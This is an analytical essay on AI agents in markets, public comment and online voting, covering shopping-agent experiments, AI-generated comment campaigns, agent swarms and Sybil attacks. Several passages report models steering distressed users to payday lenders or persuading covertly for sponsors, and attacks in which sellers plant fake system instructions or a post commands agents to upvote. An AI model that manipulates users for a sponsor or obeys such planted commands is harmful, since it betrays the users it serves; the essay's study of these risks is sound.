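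Both sides seem partly right. Shareholders could probably stay decisive over how much a firm pays out, provided courts enforced their votes, because a dividend is one number that anyone can check. If they took the profits and spent them, AI-directed spending would stop growing at 10% a year and the crossing might never come. They would have much less control over what the firm did with the money it kept. In a competitive industry, a firm whose owners insisted on large dividends might also shrink relative to rivals that reinvested everything.

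Ownership also does little for people who own no shares. Public ownership could give them some, but agents without owners, if the law allowed them, would not be accountable to any shareholders.

### What agents could do for ordinary buyers

Even while people hold all the money, they depend on their agents to spend it well. The optimistic case is that agents would do this better than most people, because searching and bargaining take time. Suppose the price of a dishwasher varies evenly between £500 and £600 from shop to shop. The lowest of *n* quotes will average 500 + 100/(*n* + 1) pounds. A person who checks three shops will pay about £525 on average, and an agent that checks 50 will pay about £502. Wealthy people already employ assistants and brokers for this. An agent could do it for everyone else, and sellers who relied on customers not shopping around would have to cut their prices.

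The gains might be larger if sellers had agents too. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magentic Marketplace* that a business may not list every product configuration on its website, and that a customer can learn about the rest only by phoning. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can go through all the options with very little effort.

To test this, the researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A typical customer might want particular Mexican dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating, and gained nothing from an order that missed any requirement. When the software gave agents the three best matches, the best models came close to the maximum possible total benefit. When agents had to search on their own, the leading commercial models still did better than picking the cheapest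 restaurant with the right menu.

But increasing the number of search results from three to 100 lowered customers' total benefit by 4.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that agents usually accepted the first offer they received (60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model) and hardly ever took the third. In the dishwasher example, an agent that took the first of its 50 quotes would pay £550 on average, more than the person who checked three shops.

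Shopping agents could raise prices even if they chose perfectly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with premium, mid-range and basic products, in which shoppers give too much weight to whichever of price or quality stands out. Shoppers who underrate quality force the premium maker to keep its price down. An agent that values quality correctly removes that pressure, so prices can rise, though in other versions of the model they fall.

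Guo and colleagues also show that accurate advice can leave a shopper worse off. Suppose she used to prefer a premium blender to a basic one. An assistant now shows her the premium blender, at a lower price than before, beside a mid-range one, and correctly ranks the premium model first. Because the two are similar in quality, the premium model's higher price stands out, so she buys the mid-range one and loses more in quality than she saves. This result is theoretical, and nobody knows how common such losses are.

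### Agents that serve users and agents that serve platforms

These difficulties arise even when an agent is trying to serve its user, but many agents will belong to companies with other interests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) contrasts "agent advocates", which act only for their users, with agents that a platform such as Amazon or Google controls for its own benefit.

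They compare the two to different kinds of human intermediary. A lawyer represents one side, while a matchmaker goes between two and may have interests of her own. Today's platforms are powerful matchmakers because they also set the terms on which the two sides can meet. eBay, for example, blocks buyers and sellers from exchanging contact details. People can still get round a platform by doing their own research or by booking a second stay at a holiday flat directly with its owner. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to do this less once an agent handles their everyday purchases, which would make it easier for the platform to favour its own products or those of sellers who pay it.

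Switching agents would also become harder, because an agent that has learned a person's habits over several years gives better service than a new one. Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents will be the norm unless governments and developers intervene, because platforms already have the users and the data and can buy promising rivals. They recommend public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own, common technical standards so that any agent can deal with any shop, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out other agents.

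An agent advocate could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It would still need a matchmaking service to find sellers, though it could monitor that service for bad behaviour more closely than a person would. Funding may be the harder problem, because the user or the public has to pay for an agent that earns nothing from sellers, and people are used to free search engines.

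### How easily an operator can steer a purchase

Experiments suggest that a company could easily steer its users' purchases. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study in which a model acts as a travel site's booking assistant. The model's instructions mention that the site has a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. The model can offer a user a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Ten freely downloadable models recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53%.

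When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and zero, but this only helps people who suspect they need to ask for one. In another test, the operator told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 out of 1,000.

Chatbots can steer people's own choices too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, among people who used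 a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the share rose to 61.2%.

Warning people and labelling the sponsored books lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could have been due to chance. A chatbot told to hide its intent was less persuasive, at 40.7%, but very few people could tell which books it had promoted.

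How much these readers lost is less clear. People whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else when offered a dollar in its place. Learning about the sponsorship lowered the share who kept it by only about five percentage points. They may have got books they liked just as much. But the sponsor had chosen which books they would come to like, and a market that responds to people's preferences doesn't protect them from a company that shapes those preferences first.

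A platform could also steer purchases through its choice of questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes this using simulated shoppers. Suppose a platform earns a commission on the lightest laptop in its shop. Its assistant asks how much the user cares about weight but never asks about battery life. The user answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the best laptop based on those answers. An auditor who looked only at the recommendation step would find nothing wrong.

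Outside the laboratory, paid steering still seems rare where researchers can look for it. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) surveyed servers that give agents access to outside tools, such as a shop's catalogue. In November 2026 they found signs of advertising on 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57%. This is a lower limit, because nearly 160,000 more servers required a login and the survey would miss any favouritism that a platform builds into its own assistant.

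Only 9.3% of the advertisements carried an explicit label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. Even when an advertisement is labelled, the user sees the label only if the model passes it on. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard tag on each paid item, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model wrote.

### How sellers and page layouts influence agents

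An agent that works only for its user still has to read what sellers write. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and badges, then asked three models to buy something suitable for a typical person.

The models were more likely to pick products that were cheaper, better rated or in the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it slightly.

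Changing the model could also change what sold. One fitness watch won 45% of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases but only about 25% of those by the other two models. When Google replaced a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release, sales moved between products, and the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. If millions of people used the same agent, a software update could greatly increase one manufacturer's sales and sharply cut another's, even if customers' own preferences stayed the same.

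This is a real weakness in consumer sovereignty, but the experiment probably overstates it. The instructions said that the user had no particular requirements, which left plenty of room for the models' own biases. When told to prioritise price, the models became much more sensitive to it and gave less weight to the badge, so users' preferences still influenced their choices.

Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In a quarter of the cases this significantly raised the product's share of purchases, once by 23.6 percentage points.

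Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much extra AI models would pay for a product promoted with a single sentence of sales talk. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a line such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials, six kinds of claim each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the extra price the models would accept ranged from 1.6% for the weakest to 21.4% for the strongest. On a £540 dishwasher, that would be between about £9 and £116.

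A claim that 10,000 customers chose a product is useful information if true, so it can be rational to pay more for a product with that claim. But the models had no way to check it, and a seller can easily write a false one.

Better models may be harder to trick. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, some businesses posted fake awards, fake reviews or text disguised as system instructions. GPT-4o often sent all its payments to businesses that used the fake instructions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tricks. But in some tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time, so resistance to fraud and skill at comparing offers don't necessarily improve together.

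### When agents bargain with each other

The best evidence on real bargaining comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its Claude models interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, which the employees exchanged in person. Afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service, so agents funded by their users may be viable. But the participants were volunteers from an AI company, and the public may be less willing to pay.

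Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, two of which gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the buyers saved roughly 12%. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, and the two groups rated their deals as almost equally fair. Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard and others had asked for a friendly approach, but these instructions had no significant effect once the researchers allowed for the prices people had asked for.

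If stronger agents cost more, rich people, who already have more to spend, would also get more for each pound. But a more capable model does not always get its user a better deal. In simulated bargaining over supplies, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that in one setting the small GPT-4o-mini earned buyers $3,349 per deal, while the much newer GPT-5.2 earned them only $2,059 because it left more of the gains to the seller.

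A generous budget can also be a disadvantage. In the simulated negotiations of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers' agents with more money to spend tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within their limit. The largest and smallest average discounts they won differed by nearly 9%. A buyer with £600 to spend on a dishwasher might get a better price by telling the agent the limit is £550.

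## Public comment and debate when agents can write for anyone

Between elections, people influence governments largely by writing to them. Many public bodies must invite comments before they make a rule or approve a building. Officials read the comments partly for reasons and facts. If a resident points out that a planned cycle lane would block the pharmacy's loading bay, planners can check, and it doesn't matter how many people mentioned it or whether an AI wrote the letter. But officials also want to know how strongly the public feels, and for that they have to count letters.

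The number of comments on a proposal is informative because writing one takes effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, makes this point in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, and worries that AI could reduce the effort to zero. Suppose 200 people in a town are furious about a road scheme and another 3,000 mildly dislike it. If a letter takes an evening to write, the council gets about 200 letters. If an agent can write one in seconds, the council might get 3,200, the same number it would get if everyone who wrote were furious. The letters are all honest, but the council can no longer tell how strongly people object. And if a lobbying firm can produce 3,000 letters on its own, the council can't even tell which side most residents are on.

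Making comments easy to write does much less harm to the arguments in them, and may improve them. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a British service called Objector, which scans a planning application for grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact and drafts a letter. Two Kent residents designed it after spending what they estimated were hundreds of hours fighting a planning application near their home. Large numbers of such letters take up officials' time, because a plausible false claim takes longer to check than to generate. But officials can reject a bad argument on its merits however often it appears, and they can use AI to group letters that repeat it.

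Personal testimony is an exception, because its value depends on the witness. In September 2026 a writer for The Contrarian tried a website that offered to help people write to California's attorney general about a proposed merger between Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. She typed 14 words thanking him for working to block it. The site's AI drafted a letter in her name that asked him to drop his opposition and described a past struggle to find work, which she had never mentioned. Antell (2026), in *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*, reports that a spokesperson for Neighbors for Strong Communities, the group behind the site, admitted this "should not have happened". The tool seems to have gone offline since. The letter would have misled an official about both the merger's popularity and the writer's life.

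### The Southern California air district

The best-documented dispute over mass comments concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered Rules 1111 and 1121, which would have set rising sales targets for electric heating and charged the industry a fee on each new gas furnace and water heater. The district estimated that the rules would eventually prevent six tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a day and save about 2,500 lives. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

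GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a firm that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted over half a million people to get its 20,000 messages, which would be a response rate of about 4%.

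District staff soon had doubts about the comments. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the listed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed sending a letter, and three knew nothing about it. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a magazine article, reports that a Sierra Club campaigner later reached four people on the list, all of whom said they had not written.

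The denials are good evidence that somebody used a few people's names without their knowledge, although a person who tapped a link in a text message might forget having done so. They are very weak evidence about the other 20,000 emails. The five people who replied to the district were not a random sample. People may be more likely to reply if they are angry about a forgery, or if they remember writing and recognise the subject. Even if the sample had been random, the share of senders who knew nothing could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Among the 172, the number who had not written could be anything from 3 to 170.

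It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick denies sending messages without consent, and Clevinger denies that the firm used AI to write emails in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Ordinary software that inserts names into templates could have produced the same oddities. CiviClick may not have sent all the bulk comments either. *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a search tool built by supporters of the rules, lists a second main source, the firm Swing Strategies.

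No one knows whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". But Klink said this in a sponsored article, and people who wanted the rules have a reason to blame the emails. The board was also under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalty on gas appliances in court, and about 250 people joined the board meeting to argue for or against the rules. For the rules to pass, two of the seven members who voted against them would have had to switch, since one switch would have produced a tie.

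Takemura reports that no formal investigation had begun by March 2026. That month, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to open one, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Some accounts have since overstated the evidence. The Sierra Club's headline states as fact that more than 20,000 comments were "AI-generated". A coalition of local governments told legislators that "many" people had disowned their letters during the district's audit, but only three had.

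### Mass comments with and without AI

Fake comments were a problem before agents could write. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. An investigation by the New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions in favour of repeal, and one college student had sent millions more.

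So AI was not necessary for forgery on a huge scale, but it adds variety. Thousands of identical letters look suspicious, whereas an agent can give each letter its own style, spelling mistakes and complaint about a boiler. An agent that controls an invented person's email account could also answer an official who writes back, and the district's check did not account for this. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. Takemura also links those emails to CiviClick.

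A campaign much smaller than the one in Southern California can also matter. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes a dispute over a rule that would phase out gas water heaters around San Francisco. A software firm sent the regulator at least 85 letters for an advocacy group, the Bay Area Council, and at least ten of the people named said they had not agreed to this. The regulator's staff noted the opposition and recommended a year's delay. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the same quarter as the Council's campaign, but the Council did not answer questions about how it used the money. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (SEJ, 2026) reports that officials in several other American communities received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

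### How agents could make a minority look like a majority

Like officials, most people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) argues that coordinated agents could exploit this. It defines a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

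Suppose an operator places agents in a gardening group, a parents' forum and a page for army veterans. For weeks they chat about tomatoes, school uniforms and old regiments. Then they start to mention, each in the style of its group, that the new voting machines seem unreliable, and they like one another's posts. A gardener with children sees the same doubt in two places, from people who seem to have nothing in common, and concludes that it must be widespread.

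Agreement among strangers is good evidence only if they reached their views independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and judge it separately, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If one operator controls all 101 accounts, their agreement is no better evidence than that operator's opinion, and it is weaker evidence if the operator is lying.

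Schroeder and colleagues distinguish documented trends from projections. Laboratory studies have found that language models can shift deeply held beliefs, and that people may rate AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda publishes duplicate articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI models will train on them. None of these findings measures a swarm's effect on what a population believes or how it votes. Schroeder and colleagues present their claims about harm to democracy as conditional.

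The most relevant field study that Schroeder and colleagues cite examined a Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran with human workers in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's posts, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators are slow and expensive, and that the agency also aimed to spread distrust. That is reasonable, but cheaper posts still have to reach people who don't already agree with them. Laboratory studies avoid this problem because their participants have agreed to read what they are given.

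The comment campaigns of 2025 and 2026 are newer field evidence, but of a simpler kind of campaign. Nobody has shown that they used lasting identities or adapted to replies. They also had a much easier target, because a regulator who usually gets five letters will notice 85, while 85 posts on a social network would go unnoticed.

As a defence, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run constant, publicly audited monitoring for suspiciously coordinated accounts, so nobody has to rule on whether a post is true. But real protests also arrive in sudden bursts, and operators will train agents to imitate them. Suppose 5,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are agents, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the human accounts. It flags 4,750 agents and 1,900 people, so 29% of the flagged accounts belong to people. Those mistakes would also do political damage, because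 calling someone a bot is an easy way to dismiss them.

They therefore suggest letting users decide whether to hide suspicious posts, and setting up an international network of researchers to publish verified incidents. They also want to make manipulation less profitable by withholding advertising revenue from swarm content and publishing audited figures for bot traffic. The audited figures seem the safest measure, because a small error in them wouldn't silence anyone. The riskiest is probably their proposal for clearly labelled defensive agents that answer false claims, which they admit a government could use to suppress dissent.

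### Four ways to produce 500 letters

Suppose a council receives 500 letters against a bus lane, all fluent and different. A firm may have signed them with the names of 500 real residents without their knowledge. That wrongs those residents, some of whom may want the bus lane and would now have to contradict letters that appear to be theirs. It also wrongs everyone who wrote honestly. If 200 genuine letters favoured the lane and 100 opposed it, the forgeries would cut apparent support from 67% to 25%.

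If the firm invented 500 residents instead, it would not misuse any real person's name, but the harm to honest writers would be the same. Invented residents may also be harder to expose, because nobody can come forward to deny writing the comments. In Southern California, such denials from real people were the strongest evidence of misuse.

One resident may also have sent all 500 letters. If she signed each with her own name, officials can count her once, and she has wasted their time without deceiving them. Other people's letters may have to wait longer to be read, but a limit on how many letters each person can send would fix that. If she signed with 500 different names, she has impersonated or invented people, and her sincere dislike of bus lanes does not excuse it.

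Lastly, 500 residents may each have asked an agent to write one letter. This wrongs nobody, provided each of them chose to write and approved the text. People who care enough to spend an evening on a letter do lose a way of standing out, and the council loses a way of identifying them, but they never had a right to have writing be hard for others. Effort was also a biased measure of how much people care, because carers and shift workers have a harder time finding a free evening than a retired lawyer does, and a letter takes longer to write in a second language.

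The writer's approval of the text matters because a model can change what the writer meant. Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) studied people who used language models to refine comments on divisive subjects in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*. The models generally kept the writer's intent but occasionally distorted it, especially when the writer's view was not strongly polarised. If the same happens in letters to officials, people with moderate views have the most reason to read their drafts carefully.

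Even honest letters can add up to a misleading total if only one side gets help. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reports on a campaign in Knoxville, Tennessee, to keep cameras that read car number plates. Neighbors for Strong Communities, in partnership with the camera company, texted residents to offer AI help with writing to officials. One recipient noticed that she got text only if she said she supported the cameras. Suppose 400 residents support the cameras and 600 oppose them, and that 30% of people write if they get help but only 5% do without it. If only supporters get help, officials would receive 120 letters in favour and 30 against, so 80% of the letters would support the cameras although only 40% of residents do.

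Campaigners have long handed postcards to their supporters, which wrongs nobody if officials know who organised the campaign and can take that into account. Concealing who is behind a campaign is a bigger problem. The Intercept (2026) quoted critics who said the group's website disclosed no founders, staff or funders. The campaign failed anyway in Knoxville, where the county commission voted to cancel the camera contract.

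California has now drawn roughly the same lines in law. Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, passed its final votes 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a human took part in a government process. It lets people use AI for their own participation as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

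The ban applies only to forgery that uses AI, even though forgery without AI takes just as much influence from honest writers. If Clevinger's account of the Southern California campaign is accurate, the ban would not have covered those emails even if every one had been forged, although other laws might.

### Identity checks and anonymous comment

The new law also lets agencies use certain tools from an earlier transparency law to detect AI-made content. That earlier law covers images, audio and video, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so the tools may be little help with emails. Detecting AI use also doesn't show whether a real person meant what a letter says, which an agency needs to know if it wants to count people. A disabled resident who dictates her letter to an AI, for example, still means what the letter says.

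Checking identity addresses that question more directly, but it can silence people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records objections from two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition. At local meetings in California, people may comment under an alias and without giving an address. The groups fear that officials trying to identify AI would have to interrogate members of the public, or could dismiss an inconvenient person as a machine.

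Identity checks can also bias the count. Suppose 200 tenants favour a rule on damp housing and 100 landlords oppose it. If a check stops every fake letter but also deters half the tenants from writing, because they fear their landlords will find out, the council sees an even split.

Checks on commenters can also reduce access. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted by Planning Magazine, points out that online comment opened the process to people with caring duties, shift work or disabilities. She suggests light checks such as asking for a postcode, but an agent can supply any postcode. Confirming an email address is slightly better, though it shows only that a person or an agent controls the account.

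Stronger checks don't have to reveal people's names to officials. Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher quoted in the same article, suggests letting people stay anonymous once they have been validated, and Schroeder and colleagues propose verified but anonymous posting online. Personhood credentials are meant to allow this by proving that someone is a real person without revealing who they are. Schroeder and colleagues warn, however, that millions of people online have no identity documents and that verified accounts can be hijacked.

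Agencies could avoid much of this conflict by checking identity only when they intend to count responses. They could accept anonymous comments and consider the reasons in them, but leave them out of any total. To gauge public opinion, they could survey residents chosen at random. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, and a lobbying firm can't add names to a sample that officials draw themselves. Officials could also ask how strongly people feel, which the number of letters no longer shows.

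The main difficulty with sampling is getting people to reply. Only 3% of the people the air district contacted did. At that rate, officials would have to contact more than 13,000 residents to hear from 400, who might not be typical. Many would also have no settled view on furnace rules. Public meetings avoid some of these problems because attending in person still takes effort, but they give more weight to people who are free during the day.

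## Voting when one person can appear as many

A planning officer who suspects that one firm wrote 500 letters can ignore their number and still consider the arguments in them. Ballots contain no arguments, so an election's result depends only on the count. When voting is secret, officials can't identify and remove false votes afterwards.

In computer science, a Sybil attack means gaining influence in a system by appearing as many separate participants. The electoral register protects national elections from this fairly well. Many smaller votes, such as online polls, some residents' votes on how to spend part of a city's budget, and members' votes in online communities, have only light checks or none. An agent can open an account, vote, and repeat this under new names for as long as its principal pays for the computing.

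### Why nobody can rule out Sybil attacks without an authority

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), introduced the term in a study of networks whose computers store files for one another. Such a network might keep a file on ten computers so that it survives if nine fail. If the ten are actually one computer using ten names, a single failure destroys every copy. A participant can check whether two names belong to different machines by asking a trusted authority, testing the machines directly, or relying on other participants to vouch for them. Douceur proved that without the authority, testing and vouching work only under very demanding conditions.

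A test can show that two names belong to different machines only if one machine could not pass it under both names. For example, a participant could send each name a hard puzzle and allow one minute for the answer. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 1,000 times that machine's computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in the minute and pass as 1,000 participants. The tests also have to happen simultaneously. Otherwise even a weak attacker can solve one puzzle after another, each under a new name, without limit.

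Vouching has similar problems. A network might admit anyone who has the support of five existing members. Five attackers, or one attacker who has already passed the test as five, could then vouch for any number of invented members. If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one ordinary machine could gain multiple identities. In a network of 1,000 honest members, she could take the test from one group of five after another, using a new name each time, and end up with 200 names, each with five honest sponsors.

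A system without a trusted authority can exclude Sybil attacks only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and more participants vouch for each newcomer than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. His result doesn't mean that every such system will be attacked. The authority can also be implicit, as in networks that rely on the organisation that allocates internet addresses.

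He studied computers, but the reasoning applies to people too. Most people used to have similar amounts of attention to give. If opening an account took ten minutes of a person's attention, nobody could open more than 144 a day. Agents remove that limit for anyone who can pay for more copies.

An authority solves the problem only if it gives each participant just one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring this. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority also has to find out about lost and stolen certificates and cancel them.

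### Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows what can happen when identities are very easy to create. Agents could post, comment and vote on one another's posts. Within days of opening in late January 2026, the site reported 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the security firm Wiz's account of finding the site's database unprotected, counted only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program because the site didn't limit the rate of registration.

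Owners held very unequal numbers of accounts, which the average does not show. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* (2026) reported that Gal Nagli, a researcher at the firm, said he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent. A few days later, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) put Nagli's total at a million. If the lower figure is right and the site counted his accounts in its total, he held a third of all accounts and the other owners averaged about 59 each.

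Even the count of 17,000 owners may overstate the number of people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 18,651 X accounts that owned Moltbook agents. About 31% had no followers, and another 7% had usernames in a pattern typical of automatic registration, so some people probably had several owner accounts. It also found that 31% of the roughly 22,000 agents it observed early on belonged to groups with nearly identical names. The largest group had 167 members.

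Most accounts did little that anyone could see. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 agents that had posted or commented by 29 March, but an account that never posts or comments can still vote.

Someone could also try to get votes through other people's agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a post titled "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now", which contained a command that would have made any agent running it vote from its own account. Limiting each person to one agent would not stop this, because every vote would come from a properly registered account.

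Nothing important depended on Moltbook's votes. The site is good evidence of how easy it can be to create many identities, but it doesn't show that anyone has used them to control an important decision.

### How few extra votes can decide a result

In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose published a way to calculate how much power a bloc of voters has if everyone else votes independently. If a million people each vote yes or no by tossing a coin, 500,000 vote yes on average. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is half the square root of the number of voters, which is 500.

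If a bloc of 2,000 accounts that all vote yes joins the million voters, yes needs more than 501,000 of the 1,002,000 votes. The bloc supplies 2,000, so more than 499,000 must come from the million. Yes loses only if the million cast at least 1,000 fewer yes votes than average, a shortfall of two standard deviations. That happens about 2.3% of the time, so the bloc wins almost 98% of the time.

| Accounts in the bloc | Share of all votes | Chance of getting its way |
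|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

To win 98% of the time, a bloc needs about twice as many accounts as the square root of the number of other voters. That is 200 accounts among 10,000 voters (2%) but only 20,000 among 100 million (0.02%), so a larger electorate gives less protection than one might expect. Among one million voters, the bloc needs 2,000 accounts, which 23 people could supply at Moltbook's average of 88 accounts per person.

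The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. Real voters read the same news and talk to each other, so their votes are not independent, and most questions have a more popular side. A small bloc can change the result only when it would otherwise be very close. If 52% of the million oppose a proposal, it trails by 40,000 votes, and a bloc of 2,000 will make no difference.

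This offers little reassurance because large blocs are easy to assemble. Overturning that 52% majority takes just over 40,000 accounts, which 455 people could supply at Moltbook's average number of accounts per person. Nagli alone had more than ten times the number of accounts needed.

### Voting rules that give no advantage to extra names

One response is to look for a voting rule that economists call false-name-proof, meaning that no voter ever gains by casting additional votes under other names. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, since one more vote can turn a tie into a win.

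*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies the voting rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody gains by voting more than once or by not voting. With two options, the best such rule selects an option if every vote is for it and otherwise tosses a coin, even if the vote is 100 to one.

If there is one vote for a park and one for a car park, each option must have a 50% chance, since the rule treats them alike. A second vote for the park can't raise its chance, because then the first park supporter would have gained by casting that vote herself under a false name. It can't lower the park's chance either, because then a genuine second supporter would do better not to vote. So the chance is still 50% at two votes to one, and the same argument applies to every further vote.

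Under Conitzer's theorem, a voting rule for three or more options may pick one at random some of the time. The rest of the time, it must draw two options at random and select the one every voter prefers, or toss a coin between them if voters disagree, as a large electorate almost always will.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, weakened the requirement by assuming that people might cast copies of their own ballot but not different ones. They showed that no rule that works without chance meets this weaker requirement along with Conitzer's other two. They also proved that under any rule that resists copying and never rewards staying at home, a second identical ballot leaves the result unchanged, so the outcome can depend on which opinions voters hold but not on how many voters hold them.

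A few voting rules make extra names useless, if yes and no votes don't have to count equally. For example, a club that votes separately on each item in a list could buy anything that at least one member wants, or only what every member wants. But the first rule lets any member spend the club's money, and the second gives every member a veto, so a city could not govern itself by either one.

### When extra identities cost something

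These impossibility results assume that additional votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), Wagman and Conitzer found a much better rule for when additional votes have a cost. Suppose getting their way is worth 1 to each voter, and each vote after the first costs *c*. Under their rule, if both options have at least one vote, the leading option wins with probability ½ + *c* × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1.

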